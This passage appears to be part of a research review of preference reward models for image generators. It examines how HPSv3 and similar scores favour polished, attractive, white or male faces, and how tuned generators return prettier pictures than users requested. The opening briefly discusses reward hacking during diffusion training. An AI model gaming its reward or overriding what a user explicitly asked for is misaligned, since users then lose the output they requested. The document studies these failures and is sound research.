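In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared training methods at the same aesthetic score on 12 other measures, including several of variety. They attribute reward hacking partly to giving every denoising step the same final reward, because early steps are mostly noise and late ones can change little except detail. Their method applies the preference reward only to the middle steps. At the same aesthetic score, it did better than the alternatives on fidelity and variety.

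Measures of variety can detect that a model now draws every city the same way, but neither they nor a held-out score trained on raters' choices can detect that raters like the result and the user doesn't. Detecting that would require the people who wrote the prompts to compare pictures from before and after training.

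## HPSv3: what a preference score does with requests for unattractive images

Users sometimes plainly ask for something most raters would dislike, such as a murky photograph or a frightened face. These requests make it easier to tell raters' taste from the user's intent, because the user has explicitly asked for a picture that isn't conventionally pretty. In 2026 a team at the University of British Columbia used such requests to test a range of preference scores. HPSv3, the successor to HPS v2, came last, possibly because of how its developers collected the labels.

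### How the labels were made

The HPS v2 dataset has 798,000 choices among 434,000 images. Ma and colleagues thought that its generators were out of date and that it lacked excellent photographs to show how good a picture can be. Their own dataset has 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images.

To fill the second gap, Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million images from the internet, mostly photographs, and used an aesthetic model to select about 58,000 of the best. They had retrained this model because, according to their supplement, the public version showed "a strong preference for oil painting". Another model captioned the selected photographs, and image generators made competing pictures from the captions.

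To qualify, raters had to give the right answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images, drawn from 600 pairs that twenty professional artists had judged. The artists reached only 80% "convergence". If that means an average artist sided with the majority on 80% of the pairs, such an artist would fail the test 37% of the time. Of the raters who passed, 89% were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, 39%, were in their twenties. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the labels then capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

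Raters saw the prompt and two images and chose the image they preferred. The team asked them to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the text together, with the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation". A rater who chose a prettier image over a more accurate one may therefore have been following the instructions.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. The model predicts a bell curve for each image instead of a single score. A wider curve means greater uncertainty and moves the predicted choice towards 50:50. This raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, but one bell curve, like a single score, can't represent both Arthur's taste and Beth's.

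HPSv3 predicts ordinary preferences well. On its own test pairs, it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 65.3% for HPS v2. Its ranking of 11 generators correlated with the human ranking at 0.94.

### What a filter for agreement removes

Suppose everyone prefers image A to image B, but raters click the wrong one 20% of the time. A label from a single rater is then wrong in one case out of five. Now suppose nine people judge the pair, and the team keeps it only if at least eight agree. The probability that eight or nine choose A is

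0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 ≈ 0.436

and the probability that eight or nine choose B is

0.2⁹ + 9 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8 ≈ 0.000019

The team would keep about 44% of such pairs, and only one kept label in 23,000 would be wrong. (Eight out of nine is a realistic threshold. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, eight of nine raters agreed and the pair's confidence score was 0.98.)

The arithmetic is the same if nobody clicks carelessly and 20% of people really prefer B, perhaps because it is darker or stranger. Their preference then determines one label in 23,000. Like Adaptive-DPO, the filter can't separate mistakes from minority tastes, because both appear as a few votes against the majority.

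The British Columbia team's criticism of HPSv3 applies to only part of the training data. Of the 1.52 million pairs, 652,000 came from the comparisons filtered for agreement. Ma and colleagues used a separate model to select another 250,000 from the HPS v2 data. The remaining 620,000 came from ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and users of the image generator Midjourney, and Ma and colleagues describe no agreement filter for them. So unusual tastes could still have influenced about 40% of the labels. Training the same network with and without the filter would show how much difference it makes.

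### Three hundred requests for worse pictures

In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "wide-spectrum aesthetics" for images that deliberately depart from conventional beauty. They took 300 ordinary captions from COCO and, for each one, randomly picked two to four visual qualities from a list of 12 that included lighting, colour and detail. The list came from VisionReward, another preference score, whose rating guide describes what a bad image looks like on each quality. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for the bad features described for its chosen qualities. For example, a request for a skier became a request for a skier lost in heavy blur and noise.

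A generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten version. Guo and colleagues used a language model that can read images to pick the one that better fitted the rewritten prompt, and they dropped ties. They then checked how often each score was higher for the picked image.

| Score | Whose choices it learned from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | nobody's (it matches images with text) | 96.5% |
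| CLIP | nobody's (it matches images with text) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | prompt authors | 85.1% |
| Human Preference Score | prompt authors | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | hired raters | 76.2% |
| MPS | hired raters | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | hired raters | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | about two-thirds hired raters | 38.1% |

In one of the examples, HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the clean image and 0.17 to the dark, noisy one that the prompt had requested.

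HPSv3's accuracy of 38% is worse than random guessing, as Guo and colleagues note, but a coin toss's 50% isn't a natural baseline here because the right answer was nearly always the unconventional image. The paper also reports F1, a measure that gives no credit for correctly picking the conventional image. HPSv3's F1 of 0.541, combined with its accuracy, implies that more than 36 of the 38 percentage points came from picking the unconventional image. A program that ignored the prompt would have scored close to 100% by always picking the murkier image and close to zero by always picking the cleaner one. The percentages therefore show how often the prompt's wording outweighed a score's general bias toward polished images, and are weaker evidence of how well the score interprets prompts.

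Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested separately how well the models match prompts to an image. They kept the image the same and checked which of two prompts received the higher score, so the image's beauty couldn't affect the result. On questions about attributes, positions and counting, HPSv3 averaged 76.5% and PickScore 63.8%. HPSv3 is better at matching at least these kinds of prompt, yet it picked the requested image less than half as often as PickScore did in the other experiment. It probably detected many of the requests for blur and gloom but gave polish more weight.

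Preference training also seems to have harmed HPSv3's ability to interpret captions. Su and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-VL, the general vision-language model they identify as HPSv3's starting point, and it averaged 89.4%. HPSv3 scored 16.6 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL on captions that use the same words in different arrangements. Ma and colleagues say they started from the earlier Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from the difference between versions. Su and colleagues attribute the harm to the pairing of two images with one prompt in preference data. The images usually differ in visual polish as well as content, so a network can predict many choices from polish alone.

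To fix this, they added pairs like the caption comparisons that Cheng Xian and colleagues used to train a generator. The resulting score improved generators' GenEval results more than HPSv3 did, although HPSv3 was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

In the table, the two scores trained on prompt writers' choices also did better than all four trained wholly or mainly on hired raters' choices, a pattern Guo and colleagues don't discuss. This may be because someone who asks for a blurry picture may well choose one, whereas a rater told to consider artistry and detail may not. But there are only six scores, and they also differ in age, size and training method. The first Human Preference Score also learned from far fewer choices than the others, so it may have done well because it kept more of CLIP's original ability to match images with text.

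### Unhappy faces, odd photographs and old paintings

The rewritten prompts often specified several flaws at once. For a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana, a Google image generator, make pictures of happy faces and then edit them to look angry, fearful or sad, with everything else meant to stay the same. They then used each score to compare the happy and unhappy versions under a prompt that named the negative emotion.

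| Score | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 gave the happy one a higher score 81% of the time. This is the clearest evidence of bias in the study, because anger isn't a technical flaw and the prompt leaves little room for interpretation. However, the unhappy face was always the edited image. If editing left faint traces, a score sensitive to image quality would be lower for the unhappy faces for that reason. Editing sad faces to look happy would show how much this matters.

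Guo and colleagues also scored existing art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, according to their poster. Nano Banana's images for the ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. About 10,000 paintings from an art dataset scored well below generated images, and some of the reward models placed them behind even early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. A collection of deliberately blurred, ghostly or surreal photographs also ranked below many generators on HPSv3, according to the project page.

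HPSv3 clearly doesn't measure artistic merit, but these results are weaker evidence that it overrides what users ask for. Its training images were generated pictures and polished photographs, and Ma and colleagues had deliberately corrected their photo filter's bias toward oil paintings. A scan of an old canvas is unlike anything the model was trained to score highly. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter in practice, since a generator trained on the score will be penalised for producing such styles either way. That seems right, though the size of the effect has to be measured in generators.

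### Generators before and after preference training

Guo and colleagues gave the original and rewritten captions to ten generators. They used a language model to judge how often the image made from the rewritten caption matched that caption better than the other image did. In the table, HPSv3 scores both images against the original caption, so a much lower score for the rewritten caption's image means the generator moved far from conventional good looks when asked.

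| Generator | Extra training | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, rewritten caption | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | preferences | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36.3% |
| PrefFlux | preferences | 13.0 | 10.2 | 59.7% |
| Flux Krea | preferences | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78.3% |
| SDXL | | 8.5 | 4.4 | 71.7% |
| Playground | preferences | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | | 11.7 | 6.5 | 70.7% |
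| same, tuned on GenEval | object accuracy | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72.3% |
| same, tuned on PickScore | preferences | 13.5 | 10.7 | 68.7% |
| Nano Banana | | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99.0% |

The results for DanceFlux, a version of Flux tuned by reinforcement learning, support the team's thesis best. Its pictures changed little when the prompt asked for ugliness, and it succeeded 20 percentage points less often than Flux Dev. It tended to produce neutral or cheerful faces when asked for unhappy ones. Playground did 14 points worse than SDXL.

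The other preference-tuned models show no clear drop in success rate. Tuning Stable Diffusion on PickScore lowered its rate by only two points, or six prompts out of 300, which is well within chance (p = 0.57). The training did make its images for the rewritten captions considerably more polished, but usually not enough to make the requested image the worse match. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and Flux Krea, which was also tuned on preferences, did best in the Flux family. Guo and colleagues suggest that Flux Krea's developers tuned it lightly or towards a narrower taste, and they note that it started from a rawer version of Flux. Comparing it with Flux Dev is therefore not a true before-and-after test.

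Preference training can make a generator ignore requests for unattractive images, but it doesn't have to. The outcome seems to depend on which score developers use and how strongly they optimize for it, though the study didn't vary these two factors separately.

The team also tested whether the tuned models failed only because they couldn't start an ugly picture themselves. It gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea an image that Nano Banana had already degraded as requested, along with the same prompt. Both models cleaned up the image, which raised its HPSv3 score by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Flux Krea.

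The team also tried prompts for social criticism, including one about the horror of war. DanceFlux returned a clean picture with a warm feeling, and HPSv3 scored it above those of four other generators. HPSv3 ranked DanceFlux's picture above Flux Krea's in all 20 comparisons on such prompts, according to the poster by Guo and colleagues. But DanceFlux also scores higher on ordinary captions, so the result doesn't show that HPSv3 penalises criticism itself. The team didn't measure how critical the images were, because they thought any number would be unreliable, and instead released the pictures for readers to judge.

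### Autonomy, reversed alignment and value capture

Guo and colleagues conclude that an image generator is a creative tool and should extend its user's agency. A generator that refuses a request at least lets the user know, whereas one that returns a prettier picture makes an aesthetic decision for the user. They describe this as developers governing in advance what people can express, and suspect that developers are partly protecting their own reputations. The evidence for that motive is much weaker than the evidence that some generators substitute prettier pictures. Their experiments can't show motives, and HPSv3's raters were asked to choose the picture people like, and nothing in their instructions concerns reputation.

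Users may then adapt to the model and the collective taste it encodes, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment." Their poster describes two loops. In the private one, a user asks for a blurry or sorrowful image, gets a glossy one, comes to think that good output is glossy, and changes the request. In the public one, polished images fill people's feeds and shape their taste, and their choices become the labels for the next generator.

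The experiments support only the first step in this sequence, the glossy picture. A program wrote the 300 prompts, and nobody used a generator long enough for their taste to change. The later steps are plausible because, as Gabriel observed, people adapt their preferences to what they have come to expect. Testing them would mean following the same users for months, or comparing how raters who have seen many generated images and raters who have seen few judge the same pairs.

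The third idea, value capture, comes from a 2024 paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. It happens when a simplified measure, such as a step count or a grade average, replaces in people's reasoning the richer value it stood for. Guo and colleagues argue that a single aesthetic score does the same to beauty. This is true of a generator in training, which is trained only to raise the score. It may also be true of people, most likely developers who choose between models by their place on a leaderboard, but the study didn't examine how anybody makes such decisions.

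*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* compares preference training with the Paris Salon, the official exhibition whose rejected artists got a show of their own in 1863. It argues that new styles are at first rejected because they don't fit the taste of their day. The comparison is imperfect. The rejected painters still had their paintings, while a generator that ignores its prompt never makes the requested picture. But a user can switch generators much more easily than a painter could find another Salon.

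### Plain defects and pleasant defaults

One objection to Guo and colleagues is that many of the traits they requested are defects. Soft focus and deep shadow are ordinary artistic choices, but some of the rewritten captions asked for objects that look broken or lines that warp until the scene is unrecognisable, which few people want. If a real user's prompt mentions distortion, a moderately distorted picture may be closer to what they had in mind than a literal one. No user wanted these pictures, so the 300 prompts measure obedience to explicit wording, which is only part of serving a user's intent. The objection is much weaker against the emotion test, since people often need a picture of an angry or frightened person.

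Another reply is that defaults should please most people. Someone who types "a train at a station" will usually be happier with a well-lit train, and majority taste is a reasonable guess when the prompt doesn't specify a style. The text matchers that did best on the rewritten captions predict majority taste poorly. Ma and colleagues found that CLIP picked the preferred image in only 48.6% of HPSv3's test pairs.

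*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, by Ba, Zhang and colleagues, describes the opposite fault to HPSv3's. CLIP, BLIP and some preference scores built on them tend to mark down rich, detailed images, because details that the prompt doesn't mention weaken the match between picture and text. When the team trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise its CLIP score, its aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and they labelled the run a crash. The same fault may have helped BLIP and CLIP with the rewritten captions, since a blurred, dark image has less detail to penalise.

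Replacing preference scores with text matchers would therefore be a mistake, and Guo and colleagues don't propose it. They accept that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default, as long as it follows a user's instructions to do otherwise. The dispute is mostly about how much weight an explicit request should have. With a single preference score, that weight depends on how the raters happened to choose. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that its preference reward doesn't explicitly monitor prompt adherence, and adds separate rewards for it.

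Nano Banana's results suggest that an image generator can make attractive images by default and still make ugly ones on request. For ordinary captions, its images scored about as high on HPSv3 as Flux Dev's. When asked for something ugly, it produced the requested picture 99% of the time, and its average score fell by more than nine points.

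## Faces: attractiveness, skin colour and gender in the labels and scores

Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 usually gave a happy face a higher score than an angry one, even when the prompt asked for anger. Attractive faces have a similar advantage, which starts in human raters' rankings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces it from there to preference scores and then to generators.

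### Ranking faces for fidelity

The team recruited 51 people online and used the answers from 47 of them. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. The team told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, on scales from 0 to 100.

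The deception allowed the team to compare two real photographs. Real photographs have no generation errors, so such errors can't explain why someone ranked one above the other. For each set, the team subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, and averaged these differences for each participant. If attractiveness had nothing to do with the rankings, the averages should scatter evenly around zero.

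The averages leaned positive in both groups. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the positive averages outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would allow, gave p = 0.0018 for the fidelity group and p = 0.0006 for the aesthetic group. A Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups by rank, indicated that attractiveness mattered more in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). That last result is fragile because the tests were one-sided, meaning they checked for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

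These p-values don't show how large the effect was. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have rated a face higher because they had just put it first. Flattering light could also make both the photograph look better and the person in it more attractive. Familiarity wasn't significantly linked to the rankings, which suggests that people weren't simply favouring celebrities they recognised.

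### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn many such choices into a ranking of generators. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees pictures from two models and picks one, and the site calculates Elo ratings from the results. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between the less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and the more attractive generated faces (67.9). Both groups started at 1500 points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished at 1562 on average and the photographs at 1438.

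An Elo gap of D points means that the stronger side should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so the gap of about 124 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The team then reversed the selection and matched more attractive photographs (63.5) with less attractive generated faces (53.7). The photographs led by only 12 points. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead if both sides were equally attractive. Being real seems to have earned the photographs nothing, even though half the participants were supposed to be judging fidelity.

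Mannering and colleagues describe these contests as constructed scenarios, not measurements of an existing leaderboard. They picked the faces using attractiveness ratings from the same people who had ranked them, which probably enlarges the gap. Leaderboard visitors also ask for landscapes and logos. If portraits made up a tenth of all comparisons and the two models were otherwise equal, a 67% win rate on portraits would give the model with the prettier faces a lead of about 12 Elo points, which would matter only between models that are already close.

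### Attractiveness in five preference scores

To test whether the scores reflect the raters' preference, the team used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one trait at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They made four random edits to each portrait for each of 40 traits, which gave 16,000 images. They then used seven scoring models to rate every image against the text "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely the scores from the five models trained on human preferences tracked the strength of the attractiveness edits.

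| Score | Correlation with edited attractiveness | Place among the 40 traits |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest traits for the other two models, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as versions of CLIP, so they probably picked up their sensitivity to attractiveness from people's choices.

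ImageReward's figure may be lower because its raters were instructed to mark each image's fidelity and match with the prompt. But ImageReward also uses a different type of network, and nobody has trained that network on the other labels to separate the two explanations. When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each image, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward and generally shrank for the others.

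The editing network may have made unintended changes, such as smoothing the skin, so the team also tested unedited photographs. They used HPSv3 because it is the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, so attractiveness could account for about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35 squared). That share is modest, but no other trait predicted as much. In a regression that discards weaker predictors as a penalty increases, attractiveness remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest predictor, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

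One pair of images shows that attractiveness can outweigh image quality in the scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, generated an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, generated an unattractive face with the same structure and no obvious errors. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all gave the older model's image the higher score.

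### A prompt for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues then used HPSv2.1 to guide generators through ReNO, a method that keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the random noise a picture starts from, in small steps that each raise the score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network, trained on people's labels of real faces, estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1.

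Before any adjustment, PixArt-α followed the prompt well, and its faces averaged 0.15 for attractiveness. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87. SDXL-Turbo's average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so a higher score should mean a closer match to the word "unattractive", yet it favoured attractive faces. Some of the rise may come from cleaner rendering, which the attractiveness network could score as beauty, but that is unlikely to explain a change from 0.15 to 0.87.

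In a smaller test, the team adjusted 300 images made from prompts for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

Adjusting the noise for each picture pushes a generator harder than most users ever will, so the team also fine-tuned two generators in the ordinary way, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, average attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became younger and more often female. At least ten of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through some form of preference training, and the documentation for another five was unclear on this. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL's developers deliberately reward facial attractiveness.

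### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

The team's correction leaves the scoring model as it is and adjusts its output:

new score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where S is the original score and A is the estimated attractiveness of the face. A program chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

loss = ‖S − new score‖² + λ × I(A; new score)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its score, and is zero when it doesn't help at all. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

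Suppose one portrait has a score of 10 and an attractiveness estimate of 0.9, and another has a score of 9 and an estimate of 0.4. With β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 0, the new scores are 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 and 9 − 0.8 = 8.2, so the more attractive face no longer scores higher.

For each of five generators, the team fitted the formula on 1,000 portraits and tested it on another 9,000. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the formula reduced the correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Before the team applied the formula, the correlations were generally much lower than with the edited faces, because the generated portraits also differed in many other ways. For HPSv2.1 they ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the edited faces.

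The correction has the same faults as the network that estimates attractiveness. That network learned one group of labellers' taste and matched CelebA's attractiveness labels 81% of the time. If a generator also draws attractive faces more skilfully, the subtraction removes credit for that skill too. The team measured how much the correlations fell, but not how well the new scores predict people's choices or how training on them affects a generator.

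The team wants scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, but the correction formula has no term for the prompt. A developer would have to switch the correction off for prompts that mention looks, including "a photo of an unattractive face", where the uncorrected score went wrong.

### Race when a score guides the picture

The classifier that Mannering and colleagues used labelled all 300 faces white both before and after noise adjustment, so that test couldn't show whether the score changes race. In their fine-tuning experiment with PickScore, non-white faces often became white.

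Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They wrote prompts for 15 occupations, such as a doctor working in a hospital, without mentioning race or gender. For each occupation, they searched for starting noise that would make the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender, such as a Black woman. They then used ReNO to raise a score and checked the race and gender of the person in the final picture. A program classified each face by comparing it with portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender.

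Raising HPS turned an average of 89.2% of non-white subjects white across three generators, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed white. Images of women also became images of men more than 39% of the time with ImageReward and 26% of the time with CLIP.

Part of this may come from the generators. They rarely draw a Black woman when asked for a doctor, and the team needed up to 400 search steps to find noise that made them do so. A large change to such unusual noise might return the generator to its usual output. However, when the team adjusted the noise to lower the score, non-white subjects mostly stayed non-white, so it matters whether the adjustment raises or lowers the score. CLIP's 36.2% shows that the drift doesn't require preference labels. The gap between CLIP and HPS doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the team gave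 each score a different weight in the adjustment.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". PickScore showed smaller differences by race, but with full-body prompts such as a person riding a bike, raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

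### Gender from the labels to the videos

Bias in the final pictures could come from the labels, the scoring model or the generator. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, measured gender and ethnicity at each stage for 42 everyday actions, such as baking or reading. The last stage was a video generator trained on image scores.

The analysis began with pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In the HPS v2 data, raters favoured men for 18 of the 26 actions with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, users favoured women for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence of a gender preference. If each action were equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven would occur about 8% of the time in HPS v2 and 48% of the time in Pick-a-Pic.

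Next, the team had the generator FLUX draw men and women performing each action and scored the pictures against prompts that said only "person". Finally, they trained the video generator on each score and counted the men and women in its videos. They also built two scoring models of their own from nearly three million artificial labels, with one set of labels always choosing the man and the other the woman.

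| Score used in training | Average score for men minus women, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| artificial labels, man always chosen | +1.53 | 98% |
| artificial labels, woman always chosen | −0.74 | 65% |

The artificial labels give the best evidence that a bias can pass from labels to generated pictures, because the two sets differed only in which gender won. The evidence for real labels is less clear. CLIP, the starting point for the three preference scores, already had an average difference of −0.07 on FLUX's pictures, and HPS v2.1 and PickScore didn't differ significantly from it. Yet training on HPS v2.1 reduced the share of men more than training on the score built to favour women did, so the average difference evidently doesn't capture everything that affects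 training. One other factor may be the drift towards young, attractive women that Mannering and colleagues found with HPS v2.1.

Training on HPS v2.1 and PickScore also brought the videos closer to equal numbers of men and women. A bias in the score can therefore offset a bias in the generator, and Cai and colleagues suggest using deliberately unbalanced labels to do this.

Their claim that raters strongly prefer white people has less support. It rests on white people's share of the preference data, which is 43% for HPS v2 and 40% for Pick-a-Pic. These figures can't show a preference without the corresponding share among the rejected images. If white people also appeared in 43% of the rejected images in HPS v2, race would have made no difference to the choices. The scores don't show a clear preference for white people either. HPS v2.0 and v2.1 put them slightly below an equal share, and PickScore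 puts them very slightly above it.

Even before preference training, the video generator almost always showed white people when the prompt didn't mention ethnicity. The chance that two of its videos for the same action showed people of different ethnic groups was about 14% before training and between 10% and 15% after, depending on the score.

### Skin tone on generated and real faces

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Mingyang Xu, 2026) questions whether audits of generated images can be trusted, because two generated people with different skin tones usually also differ in lighting, pose and background. Xu therefore took 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs, changed only the lightness of the skin in six steps from darker to lighter, and compared each altered picture with its original.

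He also used each score to pick the best of four versions of a face and measured how far the picks shifted the average skin tone, compared with random picks. He expressed skin tone as an angle used in dermatology, on which a negative change means darker skin.

| Score | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPS v2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
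| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

The aesthetic predictor seemed to favour darker skin by about one step on a standard six-step scale, but this did not hold when Xu tested it on photographs. That predictor doesn't learn from pairwise labels. Among the three scores that do, only PickScore shifted in the same direction on generated and real faces, and the shift was small. HPS v2 shifted towards darker skin on generated faces and lighter skin on real ones.

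On real photographs, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore usually scored the original higher than versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by a similar amount. Xu concludes that these two scores mostly penalise departures from the original picture. However, PickScore's scores rose when he blurred the photographs heavily.

### Why the audits disagree

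Lightening somebody's skin doesn't change their hair or the shape of their face, so Xu's test can show whether a score would be higher for the same person with lighter skin, but not whether it would be higher for somebody else. A score could be higher for white doctors than for Black doctors and still fall for both when their skin is retouched. Xu says that his results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, who had rejected skin tone as a measure because it depends heavily on lighting and leaves out traits such as hair texture.

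Cai and colleagues and Abdel Magid's team disagree about race. HPS ranked white people highest in one study and slightly below an equal share in the other. Differences between the images may explain some of this. Cai's team used scenes of people baking or fishing, where the face is a small part of the image, while one of the matched sets that Abdel Magid's team used shows only faces. Abdel Magid's team found weaker gender effects where uniforms and surroundings could also affect the score, and the same may be true of race. The version of a score can also matter, since HPS v2.0 and v2.1 lean in opposite directions on gender.

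The designs also differ in how strongly they favour high scores. Xu's program chose among four versions of a picture, whereas ReNO made 100 successive changes to raise the score. A small average difference in score between groups could therefore still produce a result of 89% white subjects. Settling the disagreement would require running all three designs with the same version of a score and the same set of faces, preferably real ones.

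### When a preference is a bias

In the rater study, whether favouring attractive faces is an error depends on the instructions. The fidelity group should have ignored how attractive the subject was, so its preference for attractive faces was a mistake. The aesthetic group had to rank by preference, so choosing the better-looking face was a fair answer. Optimising for a pretty face when the prompt asks for an unattractive one is also plainly an error.

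A prompt that doesn't mention looks is harder to judge. Mannering and colleagues hold that scores should then be independent of attractiveness, but the user may disagree. Someone making a shampoo advertisement probably wants a beautiful face and sees no need to say so, while a novelist who asks for a portrait of a tired detective may have imagined an ordinary one. PickScore, which was trained on choices made by the people who wrote the prompts, followed attractiveness more closely than every other score except HPSv2.1. The preference for attractive faces therefore doesn't come only from hired raters who misjudge what strangers want.

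It is unclear what people have in mind when they leave such details out. In a user study, *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants who described the picture they expected from a prompt rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. They said they wanted diverse pictures, but often favoured familiar, stereotypical ones. A generator that followed their choices would therefore behave differently from one that followed their stated wishes. The interviews in *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) suggest that the people Stable Diffusion drew for the word "person" were often not what users expected. Most of those users were women, and the pictures mostly showed men.

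Developers' defaults don't establish what users want. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Google's and OpenAI's image generators, given the same neutral prompts, had strong but different defaults for gender and skin tone. The two sets of defaults can't both match what people typing those prompts want, unless the two companies have very different users. The report on Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes a different goal, to vary people's appearance within the limits of what the prompt requires.

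Three experiments could help separate taste from bias. In the first, people who write prompts would state what a portrait is for, then choose between two versions that differ only in attractiveness. If a shampoo advertiser chooses the prettier face and a novelist doesn't, a general bonus for attractiveness gets the novelist's request wrong. If both choose it, the bonus reflects what they want, at least when they compare pictures side by side. In the second, researchers would damage the more attractive of two photographs by a known amount and ask people which is sharper. Wrong answers would show how much visible damage people overlook when a face is attractive. In the third, researchers would tell people that two faces differ only in looks or race and let them choose again. Those who change their minds would show that they don't endorse their first choice, and their second would be close to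 what Gabriel calls an informed preference.

For race and gender, a choice between two pictures may be the wrong thing to measure, because someone who picks a white doctor in one comparison doesn't necessarily want every doctor to be white. Researchers could show users sets of twelve doctors and ask which set they would want from a generator. People might well prefer a mixed set even if they choose the familiar face in most pairs, and pairwise labels would miss that preference.

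A preference that users fully endorse can still harm other people. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters scored the faces from all 23 generators in the comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. The study does not show how much of this comes from preference training and how much from the training images or other choices by developers. In a separate experiment, 570 people judged applicants for a customer-service job. Those who had seen applicants with highly attractive generated faces rated a later group of real people as less hireable and trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for an interview, than those who hadn't. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Records of users' choices would not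 show this harm, because it falls on job applicants who did not choose the pictures.

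## PAMELA: how far one average stands for individual tastes

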